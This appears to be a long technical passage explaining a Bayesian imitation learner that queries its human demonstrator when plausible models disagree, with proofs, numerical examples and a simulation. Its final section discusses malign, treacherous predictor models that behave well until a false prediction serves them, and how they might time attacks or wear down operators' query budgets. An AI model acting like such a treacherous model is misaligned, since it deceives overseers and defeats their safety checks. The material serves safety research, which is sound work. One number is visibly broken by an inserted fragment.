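The method also requires recordings of the demonstrator in the new environment, which may not exist before the imitator has to act there. If the environment has changed a lot, the imitator may stop in nearly every episode. The guarantee for the whole task, including the part after the imitator stops, assumes that the demonstrator can take over at any moment without penalty.

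## A Bayesian imitator that acts only where its plausible models agree

An ensemble gives no warning at the verge of the road if all its networks have learned to drive straight on. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by giving the imitator a very large collection of demonstrator models, including ones that ordinary training would never produce. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. It queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

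### One unbroken history

In this setting the environment never resets, even for training. The environment and the demonstrator can both behave partly at random and respond to anything that has happened so far. As Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, an agent in a complex environment hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. A simple safety rule that allowed only actions the demonstrator had already taken in the current state would therefore rarely let the agent act.

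The imitator also can't discard a model after one wrong prediction, because a demonstrator that acts partly at random sometimes does unlikely things. It needs no model of the world, because it predicts only what the demonstrator would do. Its set of demonstrator models must be finite or countable, meaning we could number the models. The set must include the true demonstrator policy, and each model must have a prior weight above zero. One such set contains every program that computes a policy in linear time. The time limit makes the imitator computable in principle, though still far from practical.

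### The algorithm

At every step, the imitator does the following.

1. It computes each model's posterior weight from the actions the demonstrator chose at earlier queries. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight, heaviest first, and forms the top set. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
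3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action. It takes the action with this probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability it queries the demonstrator, who chooses the action for that step.

Every model with a weight of at least α is in the top set, because the combined weight in step 2 can't exceed 1. The top set has at most 1/α members, because the nth model in the ranking can't hold more than 1/n of the combined weight of the first n. With α = 0.01, the limit is 100 models. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior weight, which the engineers have to estimate.

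All of the top models contribute to the probabilities, and the imitator samples only the action. Cohen, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as michaelcohen (2021), explained this in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* to a reader who thought that the imitator samples one of the top models and follows it. In the method of Goel and colleagues, by contrast, one policy acts and a few validators can stop it.

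Suppose the car is on the verge of the road, and models C and D each have a weight of one half. C predicts with certainty that the driver will steer back, and D that the driver will carry straight on. Each action therefore has a lowest probability of zero across the two models, so the imitator is certain to query the driver. If the driver steers back, that one answer reduces D's weight to zero.

Randomness in the demonstrator's actions doesn't by itself cause queries. If every top model assigns "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, the minimum probabilities add up to 1, so the imitator picks either action with equal probability and doesn't ask for help.

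### A worked example

In the earlier puddle example, model A had the driver pass on the left with probability 0.9 and model B with probability 0.3. We now add a model E, which puts that probability at 0.8, and assume weights of 0.6 for A, 0.3999 for E and 0.0001 for B.

| | Weight | Left | Right | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Model E | 0.3999 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
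| Model B | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
| Imitator with α = 0.01 | – | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Imitator with α = 0.00001 | – | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

B is last in the ranking, so step 2 compares its weight with α times the total weight of all three models. The total is 1, so the threshold is α. With α = 0.01, B's weight is below the threshold and only A and E count. The lowest probabilities are 0.8 for left, from E, and 0.1 for right, from A, which leaves 0.1 for a query. With α = 0.00001, B is in the top set even though it has only one ten-thousandth of the weight. It lowers the probability of left to 0.3, which raises the query probability to 0.6.

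A model excluded from the top set keeps its weight and can return. Suppose α is 0.01 and the driver answers "right" at several queries in a row. After three answers B has 0.9 per cent of the weight and is just outside the top set, but after four it has 3.3 per cent and enters it. The query probability then jumps from 0.1 to 0.6. The top set therefore doesn't have to shrink as the imitator learns. Queries become rare because, as michaelcohen notes, its members eventually agree with one another.

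### A simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a toy problem in which mistakes can lose a client permanently. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, she decides yes or no on four features: plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a setting that looks good on Instagram. Many of the clients like variety, so she says yes to each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. A demonstrator model consists of 12 such probabilities, four for each client, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models.

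A client quits once some other set of probabilities makes the recommendations so far more than 100 times as likely as the right set does. A client who wants a Michelin-starred restaurant every time quits after one recommendation without a star.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run of 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds. No client quit in any run. Requests arrive at three-eighths of the steps on average, or about 12,300 times per run, so the demonstrator had to handle about 4 per cent of them. At the other steps every model does nothing, so there is no disagreement to cause a query.

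The posterior weights at step 1,000 of one run show how cautious this setting of α is. The second client's true probabilities are 2/3, 1, 1/3 and 1, so the demonstrator recommends a starred, photogenic restaurant with few vegetarian options and no unfamiliar specialities with probability 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.222. A rival model in the top set assigns unfamiliar specialities a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/3, which halves the result to 0.111. The imitator uses 0.111 because it is the lowest figure in the top set, even though the rival model has only about one four-millionth of the true model's weight.

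Applying the same rule to all 16 possible recommendations gives a query probability of about 63 per cent for this client. By then the demonstrator had answered 44 of the client's requests, and the correct probabilities for the client had more than 99.999 per cent of the posterior weight. With the same weights and α = 0.01, the imitator would not have queried about this client.

The simulation is a fairly easy test. The true model is one of the 531,441, and each new request arrives at random, regardless of the imitator's earlier recommendations, so a mistake can lose a client but can't lead the imitator into unfamiliar situations where errors compound.

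### Why the lowest probability

Let p be the demonstrator's probability of taking an action, and θ the probability that the imitator queries. If the true model is in the top set, the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to the action is at most p, so the imitator takes the action by itself with probability at most p. The demonstrator takes it after a query with probability θp, so the total probability is at most (1 + θ)p.

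In the puddle example with α = 0.01, suppose E is the true model. The van passes on the left with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, which is exactly 1.1 times the driver's 0.8. It passes on the right with probability 0.12, versus the driver's 0.2. No action becomes much more likely than it was under the driver, and an action the driver would never take has probability zero. Cohen and colleagues use this inequality to bound how far events can deviate. The inequality fails if the true model is outside the top set. If B were true, the van would pass on the left with probability 0.83 instead of the driver's 0.3.

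The Bayesian mixture has no such upper limit. Suppose the true model never swerves and has a weight of 0.9, while a wrong model with a weight of 0.1 swerves with probability 0.01. The mixture then swerves with probability 0.001 at each step, as in the earlier half-mile drive. Under the minimum rule, the imitator never swerves. At each step it stays on the road with probability 0.99 and queries with probability 0.01, which comes to about 22 queries in the half mile. Each answer lowers the wrong model's weight only slightly, so with α = 0.01 that model leaves the top set after 239 queries, or about five miles of driving.

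A mixture's probabilities also add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a query, so an imitator that used the mixture would need a separate query rule. An imitator that followed only the model with the largest weight would need one for the same reason.

An imitator that follows only the single best model can also take much longer to correct. In the worst case, each new top-ranked model makes one mistake and is replaced by another that makes the next. michaelcohen explains that the error bound for this method grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the true model's prior weight, whereas the bound for the full mixture grows with the logarithm of 1/w. If w is one in a million, the bound is on the order of a million errors instead of 13.8. He considers the worst case far-fetched because a real observation usually counts against a large share of the wrong models at once.

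Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, justify a similar rule by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote on whether an action is harmful could overrule that member, so the committee avoids underestimating the danger by adopting its highest estimate of harm. For Cohen and colleagues' imitator, the lowest estimate is the cautious choice, because its models estimate how likely the demonstrator is to take an action.

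If any model could veto an action, one model with absurd predictions of harm could block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore account for plausibility by looking for the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. The imitator instead uses α to exclude implausible models entirely. This can't exclude a model that has predicted well so far but will mislead the imitator later.

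### The pessimistic agent

The minimum rule developed from a reward-seeking agent that Cohen and Hutter designed in 2020. This pessimistic agent has models of both the world and the demonstrator. It selects world-models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of the selected models predicts, and it follows the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

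An agent that always assumes the worst has little reason to try anything new, so it also needs a demonstrator. To decide when to query, it draws one world-model and one demonstrator model at random according to their weights, and calculates the expected reward if that demonstrator took over in that world. It queries if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the demonstrator, and that its probability of querying approaches zero.

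They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Nobody has to specify the event in advance, but a program must be able to recognise it within the computing limits of the agent's world-models. The proof uses a world-model that matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. Until then, this model predicts exactly as well as the true one, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. With a high enough β, the model probably stays among those the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent does something else or queries.

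The imitator's α selects models differently from the pessimistic agent's β. With two models weighted 0.96 and 0.04, a β of 0.95 keeps only the first, although the second has a 1 in 25 chance of being right, while an α of 0.01 keeps both. With many equally weighted models, α can be stricter than β. In a comment on michaelcohen's post, Koen Holtman considered 10 billion such models. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set contains only 10,000 of them, so the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being included, whereas a β of 0.95 would keep about 9.5 billion. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set contains every model.

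Cohen and Hutter found a simple example in which more pessimism doesn't make their agent indistinguishable from its demonstrator. The demonstrator tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns one half. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, and an observer who tests the sequence of choices will eventually become 99 per cent certain that it didn't come from a fair coin.

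For an agent that pursues rewards, this is an advantage. Cohen and Hutter hope their agent will outperform human demonstrators, and they give this as the main reason to prefer it to an imitator. But if the aim is for events to unfold as they would have under the demonstrator, a steady bias towards heads is an error. Cohen and colleagues' imitator pursues no reward and applies the worst case directly to the probability of each action.

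## What the deviation bounds say and how they are proved

As long as the true model is in the top set, the minimum rule ensures that no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator acting alone, where θ is the query probability. Cohen and colleagues use this inequality to bound how far whole histories can depart from those the demonstrator would have produced. The bounds give good protection against things the demonstrator would never do. For things the demonstrator would do only rarely, and for the number of queries, the constants are so large that the bounds are almost uninformative for a task of realistic length.

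### Five theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, |A| the number of available actions, and θ_t the query probability at step t. One constant appears in most of the results:

S = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

1. Queries become rare. The expected value of θ_1³ + θ_2³ + …, summed over the whole future, is at most S.
2. The true model stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w.
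3. The imitator converges to the demonstrator. Let d_t be the total absolute difference, over all actions, between the demonstrator's probabilities and those with which the imitator acts by itself. If the true model stays in the top set, the expected sum of d_t³ is at most S/(1 − α/w).
4. Histories stay similar. If the true model stays in the top set, the KL divergence from the imitator's histories to the demonstrator's over t steps is at most S^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).
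5. Unlikely events stay unlikely. Suppose an event within t steps has probability p under the demonstrator. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most t²S / [ln(t²S/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²S/p)^(1/3)/3)]³.

The convergence theorem and the KL bound require α to be smaller than w. The KL bound and the bound on unlikely events also require fairness, the assumption that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it.

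An imitator that queried at every step would match the demonstrator perfectly, so the other guarantees are interesting only because queries become rare. The queries don't have to stop, though. If the query probability θ_t were 1/√t, its cubes would add up to about 2.6 over all time steps, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first hundred million.

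The KL bound limits KL(imitator‖demonstrator), the direction that a Bayesian mixture does not keep small.

### Why the true model keeps its weight

The proof that the true model stays in the top set uses the reciprocal of its posterior weight, which never rises on average. In the first puddle example, model A had a prior weight of 0.2 and model B had 0.8. Suppose A is the true model. The reciprocal of its weight starts at 1/0.2 = 5. At a query, the driver goes left with probability 0.9, which raises A's weight to 0.43 and lowers the reciprocal to 2.33. The driver goes right with probability 0.1, which lowers A's weight to 0.034 and raises the reciprocal to 29. The average is 0.9 × 2.33 + 0.1 × 29 = 5, the same as before the query. When the imitator acts by itself, the weights don't change.

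Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. Suppose you buy at 5 and plan to sell if the price ever reaches 1,000. You would expect a profit if the chance of reaching 1,000 were more than 1 in 200, so the chance must be at most 1 in 200. The reciprocal reaches 1,000 when A's weight falls to 0.001. If α is 0.001, the probability that A's weight ever falls to α is therefore at most 0.005, however long the drive lasts. This bound equals α/w. Any model with a weight above α is in the top set.

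### Why all the top models become accurate

To show that queries become rare, Cohen and colleagues have to show that the top models eventually agree. They first prove this for passive prediction, where every observation is evidence.

1. Take a mixture of only the n heaviest models, in proportion to their posterior weights. Its expected squared error, summed over the whole future, is at most 6/w + 3, whatever n is.
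2. The mixture of the top n models differs from the mixture of the top n − 1 only by including the nth model. If both mixtures are accurate and the nth model has at least a share α of the larger one, that model can't be far wrong. Its error can be larger than theirs by a factor of order 1/α, and its squared error by a factor of order 1/α².
3. The top set has at most 1/α members. Adding up their squared errors contributes another factor of 1/α, and the total is at most (24/w + 12)/α³.
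4. The lowest probability for each action comes from one of these models, so the squared errors of the lowest probabilities add up to no more than this total.

The second step makes the bound much looser because a model with little weight hardly affects a mixture. Suppose the heaviest model gives "left" a probability of 0.81, and a second model, with 1 per cent of their combined weight, gives it 0.31. The mixture gives 0.805. An error of half a percentage point in the mixture can therefore correspond to an error of 50 points in the second model.

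The first step also gives a weaker bound than Hutter's ln(1/w) for the full mixture. The full mixture is a single probability distribution over sequences, so the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to the probability of the sequence so far. A mixture of the top n models changes as their ranking changes. Let ρ be the largest sum of prior-weighted probabilities that any n models assign to a sequence. Different next actions can put different models in the top n, so the values of ρ for all possible continuations can add up to more than ρ for the sequence so far.

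This excess can't keep accumulating, because ρ is never more than the full mixture's probability or less than w times the true probability. Cohen and colleagues show that the expected excess, relative to ρ and summed over all time, is at most 1/w. Their method extends the work in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) on predictors that follow only the heaviest model.

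### Where the cube comes from

The imitator has less evidence than a passive predictor, because it learns about the demonstrator only from queries. At a step with query probability θ, the top models' lowest probabilities for each action add up to 1 − θ, so θ measures how much those models disagree. θ² is at most |A| times the sum of the squared errors for the individual actions. But the prediction bound counts these errors only when the demonstrator acts, which happens with probability θ. Each step therefore adds at least θ³/|A| to the total on average, so the expected sum of θ³ is at most S = |A| × (24/w + 12)/α³.

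The convergence theorem follows. While the true model is in the top set, the probability that the imitator takes a given action without asking for help is at most the demonstrator's probability of taking it. These shortfalls add up to θ_t over all the actions, so d_t equals θ_t. Dividing by 1 − α/w accounts for the theorem's restriction to runs in which the true model stays in the top set.

The remaining proofs need a bound on the sum of θ, which is the expected number of queries. For a given sum of cubes, the sum of θ is largest when all the values are equal. If the cubes add up to 1 over 1,000 steps, for example, the sum of θ is at most 100, which it reaches when θ = 0.1 at every step. In general, the expected sum over t steps is at most S^(1/3) × t^(2/3).

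Cohen and colleagues write in their proof outline that this sum grows as t². This appears to be a mistake, since t numbers between 0 and 1 can't add up to more than t. The inequality in the full proof has t^(2/3), and t² appears in the final theorem only because a later step cubes this expression.

### From single actions to whole histories

The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the world's responses. If the setting is fair, the world's responses have the same probabilities under the imitator and the demonstrator, so they cancel in the ratio of the history's two probabilities. While the true model is in the top set, a history is therefore at most (1 + θ_1) × (1 + θ_2) × … times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator. If θ is 0.1 for the first ten steps and zero afterwards, this factor never exceeds 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

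The logarithm of 1 + θ is at most θ, so each step adds at most θ to the KL divergence. The sum of θ grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the divergence per step approaches zero.

Unlikely events are harder to handle because the bound on queries holds only on average over all runs. A rare event might happen mainly in the runs with the most queries, where the factor is largest. The proof allows for this in four steps.

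1. Let q be the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set. Even if these runs account for the whole expected sum of θ³, their average sum is at most S/q.
2. The average sum of θ in these runs is then at most (t²S/q)^(1/3).
3. The event can therefore be at most e^((t²S/q)^(1/3)) times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator, so p ≥ q × e^(−(t²S/q)^(1/3)).
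4. Solving for q gives the last theorem.

As p gets smaller, this limit on q falls very slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/(ln(1/p))³.

### The bounds in numbers

The travel-agency simulation has 17 actions: the 16 possible recommendations and doing nothing. The prior is uniform over 531,441 models, and α is 10⁻¹⁴, so S is 17 × 12,754,596 × 10⁴², or about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The imitator made about 487 queries per run on average. A probability is never smaller than its cube, so the expected sum of θ³ in these runs was at most about 487, and the bound is too high by a factor of more than 10⁴⁷. Each run has 32,768 steps and each cube is at most 1, so the sum can't exceed 32,768, and the bound rules nothing out.

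The KL bound for this simulation is about 6 × 10¹⁹. If we use the observed average of 487 queries instead of the proved limit on queries, the same argument gives a divergence of at most about 487. Almost all of the looseness therefore comes from that limit.

The bound on unlikely events is very weak even in a much smaller problem. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, S is 2 × 2,412 × 10⁹, or 4.824 × 10¹². Setting q = 1 in the proof's inequality shows that the theorem bounds the imitator's probability below 1 only if p, the event's probability under the demonstrator, is below e^(−(t²S)^(1/3)). For 1,000 steps, the exponent is about −1.69 million, which puts this threshold at about 10^(−733,800). To guarantee that the imitator's probability is at most 1 per cent, p must be below about 10^(−3,400,000).

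A simpler argument gives a much tighter bound here. Since θ is never more than 1, each step at most doubles the ratio of the imitator's probability to the demonstrator's. Over 1,000 steps the ratio grows by a factor of at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, so an event with a probability of 10^(−303) under the demonstrator has a probability of at most about 1 per cent under the imitator. Even doubling is sometimes too pessimistic, because when θ is 1 the demonstrator is certain to choose the action and the two probabilities are equal.

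The theorem eventually gives the better bound as tasks get longer. The table shows how small the event's probability under the demonstrator must be for each argument to give a nontrivial bound. An entry of k means the probability must be below 10^(−k).

| Steps | k for the theorem | k for the doubling argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 734,000 | 301 |
| 1 million | 73 million | 301,000 |
| 1 trillion | 734 billion | 301 billion |
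| 1,000 trillion | 73 trillion | 301 trillion |

The thresholds cross after about 14 trillion steps. At ALVINN's 25 images a second, that would take about 18,000 years of driving.

The theorem is therefore mainly informative about the very long run. Suppose a driver swerves with probability 0.01 at each step, and consider the event that the van swerves in at least 2 per cent of t steps. With the driver at the wheel, the probability of this event falls at least as fast as e^(−0.0039t). The doubling argument can never usefully bound the imitator's probability of the event, because 2^t grows faster than the driver's probability falls. The theorem eventually gives a useful bound because its threshold falls more slowly than any exponential. With the same S as before, it begins to limit the imitator's probability after about 8 × 10¹⁹ steps, and after ten times as many steps the bound is about 10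 per cent.

### How the bounds depend on the prior

S depends especially badly on the prior because α must be smaller than w. Since S contains 1/α³ and 1/w, it grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks. The table compares this with the total squared error of two passive predictors, one that uses the full Bayesian mixture and one that follows only the heaviest model. The table omits a constant factor from the bound for the heaviest model.

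| Prior weight w | Full mixture, ln(1/w) | Heaviest model, 1/w | S for two actions and α = w/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 4.8 × 10¹² |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 10⁶ | 4.8 × 10²⁸ |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 10¹² | 4.8 × 10⁵² |

In the worst case, the heaviest model's total error grows with 1/w. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, prove this with a fair coin. The wrong models give heads a probability of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, and all the models have equal prior weight. A wrong model closer to one half makes smaller errors but takes more tosses to rule out. These two effects cancel, so all but the first few wrong models each add at least 1/84 to the expected total squared error. With 2²⁰ models, the total is at least 12,483, while the full mixture's is at most 13.9.

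Most of the error in this example comes very late. The result also depends on how the wrong models are arranged, and Poland and Hutter find milder conditions under which the heaviest model does about as well as the mixture. The delay is not a general rule, since in an example from *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* the error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

An imitator that must avoid every catastrophic mistake also can't have a query bound that grows only with ln(1/w). In a comment on michaelcohen's post, Paul Christiano described a case with N equally likely models and N decisions. On each decision, all the models but one predict the same action, and each model is the exception once. When the true model is the exception, the action the others predict is catastrophic. The imitator doesn't know which decision this is, so it has to query on every decision until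 that one comes up. With 1,000 models and decisions in random order, that takes about 500 queries on average, while ln(1/w) is 6.9.

If the imitator had followed the majority, it would have made only one mistake here. That would be acceptable in a task that restarts, where one bad episode hardly changes the average. This is why Foster and colleagues can have a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, which equals ln(1/w) if the prior is uniform. A single mistake may be unacceptable for an agent that has only one car.

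No method can beat 1/w in Christiano's case, but the theorem's 1/w⁴ is far from that limit. Cohen and colleagues describe their proof as circuitous and don't know whether a better rate is possible. Christiano also asked whether the imitator's probability of catastrophe could be kept within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's, for a small ε chosen in advance. michaelcohen thought it could but had not proved it, and was 75 per cent confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique, not the algorithm.

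Engineers could improve the constants by letting the demonstrator act alone at first and using the resulting posterior weights as the new prior. If, at each step, models with half of the remaining weight confidently predict the wrong action, the true model's weight roughly doubles each time. It could then rise from one in a million to near certainty in about 20 steps. If the wrong models err one at a time, as in Christiano's case, the true model's weight hardly changes.

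Even after a very successful start, the bound on unlikely events is weak. With two actions, w = 0.99 and α = 0.1, S falls to about 72,500. Over a million steps, or 11 hours of driving, the theorem then covers events with a probability below about 10^(−181,000) under the demonstrator. This is better than the doubling argument, which requires 10^(−301,000), but ordinary accidents are far more likely than either threshold.

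### What the guarantees are still good for

The theorems are much stronger for events that the demonstrator would never cause. If p is zero, the imitator cannot cause the event either as long as the true model stays in the top set, whatever the values of S and t. The probability that the event ever happens is therefore at most α/w. With w = 0.01 and α = 10⁻⁸, this bound is one in a million.

In the simulated travel agency, for example, the demonstrator never recommends an unstarred restaurant to a client who insists on a star. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the probability that the imitator ever makes this mistake is at most 5.3 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 190 million, however many requests arrive.

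The only drawback of a small α is more queries. Reducing α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁸ multiplies S by 10¹⁵, and the query bound was already too loose to be informative. The theorems therefore guarantee safety but don't show that the imitator will be useful within a reasonable time. Evidence for that has to come from experiments, such as the simulation with 487 queries.

For events that are possible but rare under the demonstrator, α/w must be added to any limit on q, because the last theorem does not cover runs in which the true model drops out of the top set. With α = 0.001 and w = 0.01, this term alone is 10 per cent. The proof therefore does not rule out a probability of about one in ten under the imitator, even for an event far below the theorem's threshold.

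Unlike the T²ε bound, these results don't require a maximum cost per step. Cohen and colleagues argue that people tolerate a one-in-ten chance of bad events, but keep the chance of most devastating ones below 1 per cent. An increase in probability from 1 to 2 per cent is then much less worrying than one from 10⁻⁹ to 1 per cent, although both are about one percentage point. A theory that caps the cost of every event can't fully reflect this difference.

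Cohen and colleagues show that an imitator can, in principle, learn from a demonstrator in a world that never resets, with finite bounds on its lifetime errors, even if both the world and the demonstrator depend on the entire past. Earlier formal work on imitation assumed that the task restarts, and earlier results for agents in fully general environments described only their behaviour in the limit.

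### Later work

Later papers have used these theorems without improving the rates. Cohen and colleagues restate the query bound and the top-set theorem in their 2024 paper. Their new result relies only on the top-set theorem and the fact that the imitator's probability of taking any given action without asking for help never exceeds the demonstrator's probability of taking it, so the result doesn't depend on the constant S. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) bounds the total number of queries in a different way, but for repeated rounds with a fixed number of steps. The 2025 theorem of Plaut and colleagues covers a world without restarts, but it replaces the prior weight with assumptions about how similar situations are and how simple the demonstrator's policy is, so it isn't a tighter version of the same result.

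Part of the top-set theorem is a bound on the chance that the true model's weight ever falls below a given fraction of its prior weight. Bengio and colleagues show that this bound can't be improved in general. They also tested how cautious the top set is in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where an action causes harm if its reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of the rewards, and they compared the highest estimate of harm in the top set with the true probability of harm over 10,000 episodes.

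The theorem implies that the highest estimate is at least the true probability in at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of cases. This fraction is negative, and so guarantees nothing, once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. When an action's true probability of harm was one half, the highest estimate from a top set with a large α was usually too low.

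## Whether malign demonstrator models can exploit the query rule

The top-set theorem and the minimum rule assume nothing about the wrong models, so they hold even when some of them are malign. A malign model predicts the demonstrator well until a false prediction would serve its own goals. michaelcohen presented the imitator as a formal solution to this problem in 2021, and other researchers on the AI Alignment Forum looked for ways around it. If α is small enough compared with the true model's prior weight, their attacks very probably can't make the imitator do anything the demonstrator would never do. But the imitator may need an enormous number of queries, depending on how much prior weight the malign models have.

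### Why a demonstrator model might be malign

A collection of demonstrator models that includes every reasonably fast program also includes programs that plan. Demski (2021) argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that malign programs may be about as short as honest ones. To predict people, a program must already represent goals, plans and much of the surrounding world, and a malign program can reuse these representations. Demski also thinks that inserting a short piece of code might make any accurate program treacherous.

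In the forum debate, Rohin Shah gave the example of a program that might simulate a universe containing an alien civilisation. The aliens work out that they are in a simulation and that someone is using it to make predictions. They supply accurate predictions for a long time, which keeps their program's weight high, and then supply a false one that benefits them. Paul Christiano had described a similar scenario in 2016.

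No data can distinguish such a program from an honest one until it makes the false prediction. The usual guarantees for prediction don't rule out that prediction either. Suppose the true model has a weight of 0.001, and malign models that have matched it so far have the rest. If they all predict the same wrong action with certainty, the mixture gives the right action a probability of 0.001, which adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the total KL divergence. If the true model's prior weight was one in a million, the bound on that total is 13.8, which is high enough to allow one disastrous prediction.

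Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment" for this family of problems, first objected that the scheme assumed the problem away by making the imitator a perfect Bayesian. Shah answered that Bayesian updating acts as a training process here. It selects among models that may themselves be planners and could select a bad one. Hubinger accepted this, but still expected most of the danger to come from the ways real training isn't Bayesian.

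### What a false prediction leads to

michaelcohen's argument has five steps.

1. The true model is in the top set. This holds at every step, for ever, with probability at least 1 − α/w.
2. The imitator takes an action by itself only with the lowest probability that any top model gives it. This is at most the true model's figure, which is the demonstrator's real probability.
3. A malign model therefore gains nothing by exaggerating the probability of an action. It can only lower the minimum for other actions.
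4. Whatever probability it removes goes to a query, and the demonstrator then chooses the action.
5. The demonstrator's answer is evidence, and on average it counts against the model that predicted falsely.

Suppose a malign model has 99 per cent of the weight and the true model 1 per cent, with α at 0.001. On a cliff road, the malign model predicts that the driver will steer over the edge, and the true model predicts that the driver will follow the bend. Each model assigns probability 1 to its prediction, so the imitator queries the driver, as it did with models C and D, and the driver's answer refutes the malign model. An imitator that sampled from the mixture would have steered over the edge with probability 0.99.

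The engineers don't have to know which bends are dangerous. According to michaelcohen, the malign models make their decisions first, and the imitator queries when those decisions cause disagreement among the models. If the malign models wait for years, the imitator may not need to query during that time.

The five steps don't depend on how clever the malign model is. But they assume that the model can act only through its predictions, and michaelcohen agreed with Vanessa Kosoy that the argument doesn't cover attacks through the physical side effects of computation. The remaining attacks are attempts either to remove the true model from the top set or to exploit the queries themselves.

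### Models that err one at a time

In Christiano's case of N equally likely models, only one model disagrees with the others at each decision, so each answer rules out very few models and the imitator needs on the order of N queries. Christiano thought the true model's prior weight, w, would probably be below 2^(−10¹⁴), the weight of a program 100 trillion bits long. If so, an imitator that needed queries in proportion to 1/w would be infeasible.

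michaelcohen replied that learning would have two phases. At first, most wrong models are simply wrong, and each answer refutes a large share of them. He expected at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one to fail on a single paragraph of text. The number of queries in this phase grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. That is still a great deal of evidence if Christiano's figure is right, because raising a weight from 2^(−10¹⁴) to one half takes about 10¹⁴ bits, or 12 terabytes.

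In the second phase, every model that still matters can predict the demonstrator, and the wrong ones err only on purpose. The number of queries then depends on the ratio of the malign models' weight to the true model's. Fewer queries would be needed if many malign models chose the same moment to err, because one answer would refute all of them. michaelcohen expected this to happen often, since some moments offer much more influence over the world than others.

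Christiano disagreed. If many models err at the same moment, the imitator will almost certainly query, so a competent malign model would err when fewer others do. He imagined two billion malign models and engineers who will tolerate only a billion queries. Among the two billion best moments for an attack, there must then be some at which the imitator queries with probability at most one half. A competent model would do at least as well as it could by attacking at one of those moments, so the engineers should expect at least half the damage that the two-billionth-best attack would do.

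michaelcohen rejected the fixed budget. The imitator queries whenever its models disagree, so it never has to ration queries among dangerous moments, and he cared about the long-run share of steps with a query rather than the total. On his account, a malign model that knows the true model will stay in the top set has two options. It can make small changes to the probabilities of things the demonstrator might do anyway, or it can wait and hope that other malign models use up the operators' patience. After a billion queries, the operators might quietly raise α.

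The second option requires some models to err early, which loses them their weight and benefits only the others. michaelcohen doubted that many would do this. The models can't communicate, each of them errs only once, and a model that contributes nothing gains as much as one that gives up its weight. Hubinger pointed out that the collection also contains programs that do cooperate. michaelcohen answered that extra instructions to cooperate would make a program longer and so reduce its prior weight. Another participant, Ofer, suggested that a malign model might prefer another malign model's success to the near-certain end of the experiment. michaelcohen thought that most would see little value in either outcome.

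The malign models' motives affect only the number of queries. If the true model stays in the top set, the imitator is equally safe from forbidden actions whether or not the malign models cooperate.

### Kosoy's threshold algorithm

Under the minimum rule, any top model can force a query, however little weight it has. Kosoy sketched a rule that ignores small minorities. It assumes that there are two possible actions, 0 and 1, and that each model predicts one of them with certainty. The engineers also have to know ε, an upper limit on the malign models' total prior weight, and δ, a lower limit on the true model's prior weight. They first discard every model with a weight below δ.

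At each step, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the unrefuted models that predict 0, and p₁ the total for those that predict 1.

- If p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε, or if no remaining model predicts 1, the imitator takes action 0.
- If p₁ is greater than p₀ + ε, or if no remaining model predicts 0, it takes action 1.
- Otherwise it queries, and discards the models that were wrong.

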